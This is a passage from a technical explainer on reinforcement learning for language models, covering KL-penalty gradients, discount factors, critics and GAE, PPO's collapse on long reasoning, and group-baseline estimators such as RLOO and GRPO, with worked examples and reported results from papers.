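Multiplying out gives one term $\rho_m\omega_t$ for every pair of positions. If $m$ comes before $t$, the prefix $s_t$ already determines $\rho_m$. The average of $\omega_t$ given that prefix is zero, so these terms vanish. If $m$ comes after $t$, the argument fails, because the choice of $y_t$ influences $\rho_m$. What remains is

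$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{m=t}^{n}\rho_m\Big)\omega_t\Big].$$

Each token pays for its own log-ratio and for those of all later tokens.

The per-token version takes the divergence between the two next-token distributions at each prefix of the sampled response. It differentiates each one while holding the prefix fixed, and adds up the results:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\rho_t\,\omega_t\Big].$$

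With a per-token KL penalty, each token is penalized only for its own divergence from the reference model. The expected sum of these divergences equals the divergence between whole responses, but the gradient differs from that of a whole-response penalty because it leaves out how a token changes which prefixes the model will reach.

In the four-token example, the response-level gradient penalizes the first token for log-ratios totaling 1.4, while the per-token gradient penalizes it for 0.4. The second token's own log-ratio is −0.1, which gives it a small bonus. Adding the log-ratios of the two tokens after it brings the sum to 1.0 and turns the bonus into a penalty.

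The earlier example with two-token responses shows the effect on the average gradient. Suppose the reference model always gives A a probability of 0.5. The policy differs from the reference only at the prefix A, where it gives a second A a probability of 0.8 and the divergence is 0.193. The per-token gradient for the first token is zero because the policy and the reference agree there. The response-level gradient is $0.25 \times 0.193 = 0.048$, which makes an opening A less probable because it leads to a prefix where the policy differs from the reference.

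The term "per-token KL" can refer to either the response-level gradient or a local, token-level one. PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token, and the return adds up all the later penalties. With exact values and no discounting, its expected gradient is therefore the response-level one. This is why *EMA Policy Gradient* can list InstructGPT under response-level KL although OpenAI described a penalty at each token. GRPO puts its per-token term in the loss instead, so the gradient of that term ignores how a token affects later penalties.

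Only the response-level gradient is the gradient of the KL-penalized objective that the bandit and the token-level MDP share. *EMA Policy Gradient* acknowledges this but still recommends the per-token version for reasoning and tool use, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. A plausible reason is that, in a response of 10,000 tokens, the response-level penalty on the first token is a sum of 10,000 random log-ratios, most of which have little to do with that token.

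The experimental support is weaker. The paper reports results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine, with accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks. WARP, an earlier method with a response-level penalty, reached 10.6%. GRPO reached 31.2%, and GRPO with a slowly moving reference model reached 34.8%. But WARP and GRPO differ in more than the penalty, and both GRPO runs use per-token KL, so the gap between those two runs reflects the moving reference. A test of the recommendation would need to change only the KL gradient.

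With a learned reward model, the KL penalty is meant to keep responses close to text that the reward model can judge. It should therefore discourage even an ordinary opening if that opening reliably leads to strange text, and only the response-level gradient does this. This protection is less necessary when an exact checker grades mathematical answers, and Lambert reports that many training runs with such checkers drop the KL penalty entirely.

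### Why the discount factor is normally 1

A discount factor below 1 keeps the total reward finite in a task that never ends, and it makes a learner prefer early rewards to late ones. RLHF needs neither effect. Yang and colleagues note that the undiscounted return is well defined because every response ends. Lambert adds that the reward model scores the completion as a whole, so there is no principled reason to give some tokens less weight.

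With $\gamma$ below 1 and a terminal reward, the objective becomes

$$J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,n-1} R(x,y)\big],$$

and the length $n$ is now part of what the policy optimizes. The effect depends on how $1-\gamma$ compares with the length of the response. The table shows what a final reward of 1 is worth at the first token.

| Discount factor | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
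|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.0066 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.0067 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

A discount factor of 0.99, which is common in other areas of RL, would nearly erase the reward at the end of a 500-token answer. The KL penalties on the first few tokens would keep almost their full weight, so the penalty would dominate the discounted return.

Discounting favors short responses when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative, because the reward shrinks toward zero as the response gets longer. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a score of −1 counts as −0.37 after 100 tokens but only −0.0066 after 500, so the policy can improve its return by padding a bad response.

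Discounting is awkward for a learned reward model because the model's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose a 100-token response scores 0.5 and a 200-token response scores 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, they are worth 0.18 and 0.14, so the short response has the higher value. Subtracting 2 from every score changes none of the preferences that the reward model predicts, but the discounted values become −0.55 and −0.14, and the long response now has the higher value. Without discounting, the long response is better by 0.5 in both cases.

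Many implementations also depart from the gradient of $J_\gamma$. The exact gradient gives every token in a response the same weight, $\gamma^{n-1}R$, before any baseline. But Lambert's sample code, like most PPO code, computes the return from each token onward, which for a terminal reward is $\gamma^{n-t}R$. In a 500-token response with $\gamma = 0.99$, the last token then receives the full reward and the first receives 0.0066 of it. Training would therefore mostly adjust the ends of responses. This effect on credit is separate from the effect on length. The parameter λ in PPO's advantage estimates also reduces the weight of distant signals, but it changes only the estimator, not the objective.

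### What a horizon of one means

Setting the horizon of the token-level MDP to one, or equivalently setting $\gamma = 0$, gives a different algorithm from the bandit, even though a bandit also has a horizon of one step. With $\gamma = 0$, each token receives credit only for its own immediate reward. If the only reward is terminal, every token but the last has a return of zero.

In the two-token example, setting $\gamma = 0$ reduces the gradient for the first token's logit from 0.2 to 0, so the policy never learns that A is the better first token. The gradient for the second token's logit after an A stays at 0.08. An ordinary response ends with the end-of-sequence token, so training with $\gamma = 0$ would adjust the probability of stopping there and leave the rest of the text as the initial model would write it, apart from side effects through shared parameters.

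The confusion comes from the word "step". The bandit's single step is the whole response, so every token in it gets credit for the reward, whereas the single step of a token-level MDP with $\gamma = 0$ is one token. A horizon of $k$ tokens is an intermediate case, in which only the last $k$ tokens get credit for the final reward. There is little reason to choose a $k$ smaller than the response length when all the reward arrives at the end.

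A short horizon makes more sense when each token has an informative reward. The per-token KL gradient, for example, is the gradient a policy-gradient algorithm would compute with $\gamma = 0$ for the KL penalty. GRPO combines it with an undiscounted score, so one training run can have different horizons for different rewards.

### Discounting on purpose

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token requires computation, so a preference for short responses can be useful. Yang and colleagues call discounting "largely unexplored" as a way to control length in language models, but a few papers have tried it.

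The most direct attempt comes from Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the zero point has a definite meaning, and padding a wrong answer gains nothing. Let $p$ be the probability of success and $L$ the average length of a successful response. For $\gamma$ close to 1, they show that

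$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big).$$

The leading term is the success rate, and response length appears only in terms multiplied by the small factor $1-\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best policy therefore has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses.

How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the task. Suppose one policy solves 90% of problems in 1,000 tokens and another solves 80% in 500. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, their discounted values are 0.81 and 0.76, so the more accurate policy ranks higher. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are 0.33 and 0.49, so the shorter one does. The ranking changes at about $\gamma = 0.9998$. The paper's general bound on the approximation error also requires $\gamma$ to be very close to 1. For responses of up to 2,048 tokens, the bound is 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.9999$ but about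 2.1 at $\gamma = 0.999$, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1.

In practice, Ayoub and colleagues compute the discount once per response. They count the reasoning tokens $K$, multiply the correctness reward by $\gamma^K$, and train with GRPO. This is a bandit with a length-dependent reward, and since GRPO gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, early tokens get as much credit as later ones. They don't discount the formatting reward or include the final answer's tokens in $K$. Discounting the entire response lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

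The results show shorter responses at similar accuracy:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Mean tokens without | Mean tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

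The way $\gamma$ was chosen explains part of the match in accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues tried several values and reported the one with the shortest responses among those that matched or exceeded the undiscounted run's training accuracy. They also gave the discounted runs more samples where needed, so that both trained on a similar number of tokens. The results show that these models wrote more than they needed to, but not that any $\gamma$ near 1 will preserve accuracy. In a further experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, stronger discounting shortened responses but could lower accuracy.

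An alternative to discounting is to subtract a small fixed penalty from the reward for every token. Ayoub and colleagues regard the two as equivalent when the penalty is small. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prefers discounting, because a model can reduce its total penalty by giving up early, and training may get stuck there. The disagreement is mostly about problems that the model rarely solves. A fixed penalty also applies to failed responses, so if the model cannot solve a problem, its best response is an empty one. Discounting leaves a reward of zero unchanged, so it does not penalize failed responses for their length.

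Discounting also risks early stopping. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a policy that changes too fast can collapse, learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason. They guard against this with a KL penalty toward a reference model, which they periodically replace with the current policy. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* says that discounting creates no misleading local optima, which looks too optimistic given that warning. It acknowledges that discounting can weaken distant rewards more than intended.

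*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO and gave each type of reward its own discount factor to control how credit was assigned within a response. A low factor worked best for the repetition penalty because it concentrated the penalty on the repeated tokens. The correctness reward needed a high factor so that good steps early in the reasoning still received credit for the final answer. With a lower correctness factor, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly abandoned those that did not seem to lead straight to an answer.

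## Value functions over partial responses

A value function estimates at each point how well the response is likely to turn out, so it can assign credit by content rather than by position, as discounting does. This is the main practical advantage of the token-level MDP, but it requires a critic that can distinguish promising prefixes from hopeless ones. Several studies have found that ordinary critics mostly cannot, and researchers disagree about whether to fix them or stop using them.

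### One number per prompt or one per prefix

Suppose a model solves a math problem in 40% of its attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. In the bandit formulation, the problem has a single value of 0.4. In the token-level MDP, the value starts at 0.4 but might rise to 0.9 when the model finds the right substitution and fall to 0.1 after an arithmetic slip. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated such values on competition problems and found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success. A good value function would identify the few steps that change it substantially.

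A prefix has a value only relative to the policy that will complete it. A strong model may nearly always finish a partial proof correctly when a weak one would usually fail, so the text alone is not enough to estimate the value. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 estimated values inaccurately when it had too little information about the model that would finish the response. Because the policy changes throughout training, the critic's estimates must change with it.

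### Training a critic

The critic is usually a second language model, often as large as the policy, with an output layer that returns one number instead of next-token probabilities. Developers start it from the SFT model or the reward model. At every prefix of a sampled response it makes a prediction $V_\phi(s_t)$, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters, and training minimizes the squared error

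$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(V_\phi(s_t)-G_t\big)^2,$$

where $G_t$ is the return from token $t$ on. With a terminal reward, no KL penalty and no discounting, $G_t$ equals $R(x,y)$ at every position. A correct response of 1,000 tokens therefore supplies 1,000 training examples, all with the target 1.

Predicting the mean of those targets gives the lowest average squared error, so a critic trained on many responses with the same prefix would learn the fraction that succeed, even though no individual target is the value itself. In practice, almost every long prefix occurs only once, so the critic has to generalize from similar ones.

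Kazemnejad and colleagues put the extra memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer at 112 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter. Each response also requires one pass through the critic to obtain the values, then a forward and a backward pass to train the critic. GRPO and RLOO avoid this extra memory and computation, but they require sampling several responses to each prompt.

### Generalized advantage estimation

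PPO turns the critic's predictions into advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). The starting point is the temporal-difference error, which measures how far the prediction moved after one token, plus any reward for that token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t).$$

The value after the last token is 0. If the critic were exact, $\delta_t$ would be the token's true advantage. GAE adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

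$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. For example, suppose $\gamma=1$ and a correct four-token response receives a terminal reward of 1. If the critic predicts 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 at the four prefixes, the temporal-difference errors are 0.1, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.3.

| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
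| 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

At λ = 0, the update makes token 2 less probable because the critic's prediction fell after it. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and each token's advantage is $R - V_\phi(s_t)$. Token 2 becomes more probable because the final reward was higher than the critic predicted at that point. The critic is only a baseline in this case, so it cannot bias the gradient. Lower values of λ rely more on the critic's predictions and less on the noisy outcome, which helps if the predictions are accurate but biases the gradient if they are not.

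Collecting terms for $\gamma = 1$ shows how much each ingredient counts:

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{n-t}R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-t}\lambda^{k-1}V_\phi(s_{t+k}) - V_\phi(s_t).$$

A common default is λ = 0.95. For a token 100 steps before the end, the reward then has a weight of $0.95^{100}\approx 0.006$, as *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calculates. The other 99.4% is on the critic's predictions for later prefixes, and about half of it is on the next 14. So the token gets useful credit only if those predictions reflect its effect within the next sentence or so. For a token 1,000 steps before the end, the direct weight of the reward is about $5\times10^{-23}$.

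The reward still influences early tokens through the critic, which was trained on finished responses. If the critic were exact, this indirect influence would be enough, and every λ would give the same expected gradient.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traces the default of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and returns vary widely. There is less reason to rely so heavily on the critic when a response receives a single bounded score at its end.

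### How well critics distinguish prefixes

In text generation, unlike in most RL environments, researchers can return to any intermediate state by feeding the prefix back into the model. They can then average the rewards of many fresh continuations to get an unbiased estimate of that state's value, and check the critic against it.

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked PPO's critics against 256 continuations per reasoning step. The critics' explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that their predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which is usually taken as a sign of good training. But the 7-billion-parameter model's critic stayed near chance for most of training at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew toward the end of a solution. They suggest that the critic can rely on memorization for early steps, which resemble the training data, but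 not for later steps, which are more varied.

A critic can have high explained variance and still rank steps badly if it mainly learns which prompts are easy. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Hista and Numca*. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a critic on its responses, and compared the critic's predictions with sampled values at about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 math problems. The table gives the average absolute error, with the critic trained at λ = 1.

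| Estimate of a prefix's value | Average error |
|---|---|
| Mean reward of 40 responses to the same prompt | 0.164 |
| Critic, on problems it had not seen | 0.161 |
| Critic, on problems it had trained on | 0.152 |

The critic's predictions clustered tightly around the group's mean reward. It had learned roughly one value per prompt, as in the bandit formulation, and repeated it at every prefix. Part of each error is noise in the reference values, which come from only 20 continuations each. For a prefix with an even chance of success, that noise alone produces an average error of about 0.09, so the critic's true lead over the group mean could be somewhat larger than the table shows.

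Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call the pattern "value flattening". In a PPO run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the sampled values jumped within a response while the critic's predictions stayed nearly level. They trace it partly to the loss. When every position has the same target $R$, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n (v_t-\bar v)^2,$$

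where $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction. The second part is the variance of the predictions within the response, so for any single response a flat line is best. This would not stop a critic with unlimited data from learning the true values, since successes and failures that share a prefix would pull its prediction toward the right average. But when each long prefix appears once, little in the data works against a flat line.

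Li and colleagues identify the overlap between neighboring prefixes as a second cause. Neighboring prefixes differ by one token, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction and the critic's predictions for them rise or fall together. As PPO training went on, the critic got better at separating correct from incorrect responses, but its predictions varied less within each response. Such a critic is little better than a prompt-level baseline, which helps explain how SPPO, whose critic estimates value from the prompt alone, could beat ordinary PPO.

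### Estimating values without a critic

VinePPO uses sampled continuations for training as well as for checking value estimates. At the start of each reasoning step, the current model writes nine continuations, and their mean reward is the value estimate. The change in this estimate from one step to the next becomes the advantage of every token in the step. The gradient is unbiased with any number of continuations, and using more reduces its noise.

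Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned the settings for PPO and changed only the value estimation for VinePPO, so the comparison isolates the quality of the value estimates. On MATH and GSM8K, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Its iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. It still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.51 times as fast with the larger model and 3.0 times as fast with the smaller one.

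This is strong evidence that accurate prefix values help. But the solutions to these problems are short, and a 10,000-token response has more steps to evaluate and longer continuations to sample from each. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for estimates that reuse the responses a GRPO-style algorithm already samples. Their first method, Numca, treats the numbers in a solution as milestones. It pools all responses to a prompt that have produced the same set of numbers so far and averages their final rewards. Their second, Hista, compares prefixes by the model's internal representations and averages the rewards of the responses with the most similar prefixes.

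On general math problems with a 3-billion-parameter policy, Hista's average error was 0.145, compared with 0.187 for a critic and 0.208 for the group mean. Numca was best where solutions contained many numbers, but on science questions it did no better than the group mean.

The gains in training were much smaller. Adding Hista to DAPO, a successor to GRPO, raised the average over eight benchmarks from 53.1 to 53.6 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 57.2 to 58.3 for a 14-billion-parameter one. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average fell from 46.3 to 45.9. Either the improved values are still too inaccurate to help much, or coarse credit assignment hurts these models less than the benchmark errors suggest.

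### Why PPO collapsed on long responses, and the repairs

Poor critics did more visible damage when researchers began training models to reason at length. When Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance applied standard PPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition math, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell soon after training began.

Yuan and colleagues blamed two habits carried over from earlier RLHF, one of which was starting the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished text. Used as a critic, it predicts a value that rises as the response gets longer, so each token seems to improve the response. GAE adds up these spurious gains. If the prediction rises by $c$ per token, the bias in the advantage estimate for a token far from the end approaches $c/(1-\lambda)$, or $20c$ at λ = 0.95, while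 tokens near the end get less. They do not derive the drop in length from this bias, but the drop disappeared when they removed the bias.

The other habit was using λ = 0.95 to compute the critic's training targets. Those targets are the GAE advantage plus the critic's old prediction, so for tokens far from the end of the response, they contain almost none of the actual reward. The critic then learns mostly from its earlier predictions.

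Their method, VC-PPO, has a remedy for each problem. It first trains the critic on responses from a frozen policy, and it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy's advantages. VAPO, from the same company a month later, added a λ that depends on the response length $n$:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha n}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

The next table shows the percentage of single attempts that each method got right on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The two columns come from different set-ups, so scores are comparable only within a column.

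| Run | VC-PPO experiments | VAPO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without critic pretraining | – | 11 |
| Full method without separate λs | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method without length-dependent λ | – | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Critic-free comparison | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

In both sets of experiments, the repairs to the critic account for most of the recovery. The lead over critic-free training is harder to attribute, because VAPO also includes an extra loss that imitates correct responses. Without that loss, VAPO scored 54, only 4 points above DAPO.

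Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The run without separate λs also scored 29.4%, so it probably used 1 for both. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so the gain at 0.99 suggests that a repaired critic's predictions at later tokens were useful.

With VAPO's formula at α = 0.05, the reward's weight at the first token is still only about $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$, or two billionths, for a response of almost any length. The formula mainly changes GAE's horizon, which becomes about 5% of the response (500 tokens out of 10,000) instead of a fixed 20 tokens. For responses under 400 tokens, it sets λ below 0.95.

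*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses α = 0.4, which gives the reward a weight of about 0.08 at the first token. Most critics can output any number, and with rewards of 0 or 1, the paper's critic made predictions far outside that range, which destabilized training. Forcing the output into the range fixed this. Explained variance, a common diagnostic, was misleading when the critic's targets contained its own predictions, because it rose to nearly 1 while training was still unstable.

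Li and colleagues apply the critic's loss at only three well-separated positions per response to reduce value flattening. This cut the squared error of the critic's predictions by 36% at a point 30% of the way through a response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. It also improved the trained policies at both model sizes they tested, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### λ and the length of responses

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* argues that a λ below 1 affects response length even without a discount factor. Let $R' = r - V_\phi(s_n)$ be the surprise at the last token. If the critic's predictions hardly change before that, a token's advantage is about $\lambda^{n-t}R'$, and the average over the response is

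$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\lambda^{n-t}R' \approx \frac{R'}{n(1-\lambda)}.$$

PPO's loss is proportional to minus this average. At λ = 0.95 and $R'=-0.5$, the negated average is about 0.1 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000. The paper concludes that PPO favors longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. The paper tests this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that the model always failed, with a constant reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the responses got longer.

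The argument has a gap because the optimizer follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and never compares the loss of a short response with that of a long one. A λ below 1 does produce a related effect through the gradient, because it concentrates the negative advantage on the last tokens of a failed response, including the end-of-sequence token. Making that token less probable would lengthen later responses.

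Either way, the effect depends on an inaccurate critic. If the reward is always −0.5, an accurate critic predicts −0.5 everywhere, and all advantages are zero. The approximation also requires the critic's predictions to change very little from token to token. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a steady drift of $|R'|/1000$ per token is enough to match the main term. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the drift was large and the responses got shorter, even though wrong answers received a reward of −1.

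At λ = 1, the changes in the critic's predictions add up to the difference between the last and first predictions, so their sum cannot exceed the critic's range. The paper also warns that noise grows in proportion to length at λ = 1, but its bound assumes that small changes can keep adding up in one direction. The warning therefore applies to critics with unlimited outputs, which is one more reason to bound them.

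### Whether a critic is worth building

Many developers have given up on critics. The clearest statement comes from Alibaba's Qwen team in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which leaves out value-based methods because the team found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable value models in a general and scalable way. The paper reports no experiments on this point, but the team routinely trains large models, and its account is consistent with the measurements of ordinary critics.

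The 2026 results count against the stronger reading that reliable critics are impossible. Qi and colleagues compared their repaired critic, using one response per prompt, with a group baseline using 16 per prompt. Both used the same total number of responses and the same policy objective. The critic did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, and about equally well with the latter's base version. The claim about generality is still open. The tests covered only math and rubric-graded answers, the method needs a known reward range, and matching the number of responses doesn't account for the compute needed to train the critic.

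Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, offer a reason why such comparisons disagree. A critic makes the gradient less noisy but can tilt its direction, and a larger batch removes only the noise. They approximate the expected cosine similarity between a batch's gradient and the true one, where 1 means the same direction, as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

$B$ is the number of responses in the batch, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the similarity without noise. Suppose PPO has $c=0.6$ and $\nu=100$, and GRPO has $c=0.95$ and $\nu=1000$. The similarity is then 0.37 for PPO and 0.23 for GRPO with 64 responses, and 0.59 for PPO and 0.85 for GRPO with 4,096.

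More than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, broadly followed this pattern. On math with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO outperformed PPO from 1,024 responses per batch when PPO relied heavily on its critic (α = 0.1). When PPO relied on it lightly (α = 1.5), GRPO matched PPO from 256 responses per batch but never surpassed it. These conditions favored PPO because Wei and colleagues pretrained the math critic and gave it the reference answer and a solution, neither of which the policy received. They estimated that even this critic justified its compute only at small batch sizes, because GRPO used less total compute once it matched PPO's performance.

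## Gradient estimators that treat the response as one action

A developer who drops the critic still needs a baseline, usually an average of the rewards of other responses. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that RL for reasoning models has converged on averaging over several responses to the same prompt. These estimators fit the bandit formulation because each response has a single advantage that depends only on its total reward. They differ in the baseline and in how they scale the advantage. The choice of how to average the loss over tokens is less visible, but it can change which responses the model learns to write.

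### REINFORCE with a baseline

For one sampled response of $n$ tokens, REINFORCE estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = \big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

The simplest baseline $b$ is the average of all rewards so far in training. It takes almost no computation and needs only one response per prompt, but it doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the running average is 0.5. A typical response then gets an advantage of +0.5 on a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, and −0.5 on a prompt that it solves 10% of the time. The expected gradient is still correct, but much of each advantage reflects the prompt rather than the response, and this adds noise.

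Longer responses can make the estimate noisier too. Wei and colleagues derive a bound for rewards between 0 and 1 and no baseline. Let $\omega_t$ again be the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability, and let $C$ be an upper limit on its average squared length. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{n}\omega_t\Big\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\|\omega_t\|^2\;\le\;Cn.$$

The products of different tokens' gradients average to zero because each $\omega_t$ has mean zero given its prefix. The bound is therefore proportional to the length of the response.

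### Comparing responses to the same prompt

RLOO samples $G$ responses to each prompt and uses the others' average reward as the baseline for each one:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

RLOO's baseline adjusts to the difficulty of the prompt without a critic. It leaves out the response's own reward, which keeps it independent of that response and the gradient estimate unbiased. Ahmadian and colleagues show that with two responses, RLOO raises the log-probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, both in proportion to the gap between their rewards.

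GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If a model answers a math problem four times and only the first answer is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the first answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each.

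| Estimator | Baseline | Advantage of the correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0 for the correct response, 1/3 for the others | 1 | −1/3 |
| Mean-centered (Dr. GRPO) | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 0.25, then division by 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO keeps its baseline independent of each response by leaving out that response's own reward. Dr. GRPO's group mean includes that reward, but Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$, or 3/4 in this example. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference, so they regard the two methods as practically equivalent.

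In every row, the correct response's advantage is three times as large as a wrong one's and has the opposite sign, so all three estimators give gradients in the same direction for a single prompt. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters when a batch contains several prompts, because it changes their relative weights. It doubles the gradient for a prompt with 8 of 16 responses correct (standard deviation 0.5) and multiplies it by 4.1 for a prompt with only 1 of 16 correct (standard deviation 0.242).

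Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, since prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves get extra weight. It also changes the objective. With 0-or-1 rewards, a success rate of $p$ and a large group, the expected gradient for a prompt is approximately

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

GRPO then maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, whereas the bandit and the token-level MDP both maximize the average of $p$. Both averages are highest when the model solves every prompt, so the choice between them matters only when getting better at some prompts means getting worse at others.

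The extra weight is not obviously a mistake. Lambert points out that a prompt with one success in many attempts may provide an especially valuable training signal, and Dr. GRPO gives it less weight. Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to defend for continuous rewards, such as a reward model's scores. Wei and colleagues warn that the standard deviations of different groups can then differ by orders of magnitude, so uninformative groups can get too much weight. Scores of 1.51, 1.50, 1.50 and 1.50 produce the same GRPO advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, even though the reward model scored the four responses almost equally.

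### One advantage for every token

Training code computes the loss token by token, so these algorithms copy the response's advantage to each of its tokens. In the RLOO row, every token of the correct response gets a weight of 1, whether it belongs to the decisive step or an unnecessary one. Every token of a wrong response gets −1/3, even if the only error is in the last line.

As in the two-token example, the errors cancel on average, because good steps appear more often in successful responses than in failed ones.

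*EVPO* (2026) describes PPO and GRPO as two extremes in the choice of baseline. With a terminal reward and $\gamma=\lambda=1$, PPO can assign different advantages to the tokens of a response only because its baseline changes from prefix to prefix, while GRPO uses the same baseline for every token. *EVPO* finds that the sign of the critic's explained variance reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts.

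### The 2024 test of REINFORCE against PPO

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues ran the main early comparison of these estimators with PPO. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest because the models were small and the responses short, but researchers still cite it as evidence for the bandit formulation. They trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on two public datasets, TL;DR for summarizing Reddit posts and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data for replying in a dialogue. For each combination of model and dataset, all methods used the same reward model.

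GPT-4 then compared each method's responses to 1,000 test prompts with reference texts, which were the dataset's summaries for TL;DR and the replies annotators had preferred for HH. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. It also includes RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on the best of several sampled responses, and DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

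| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 responses per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
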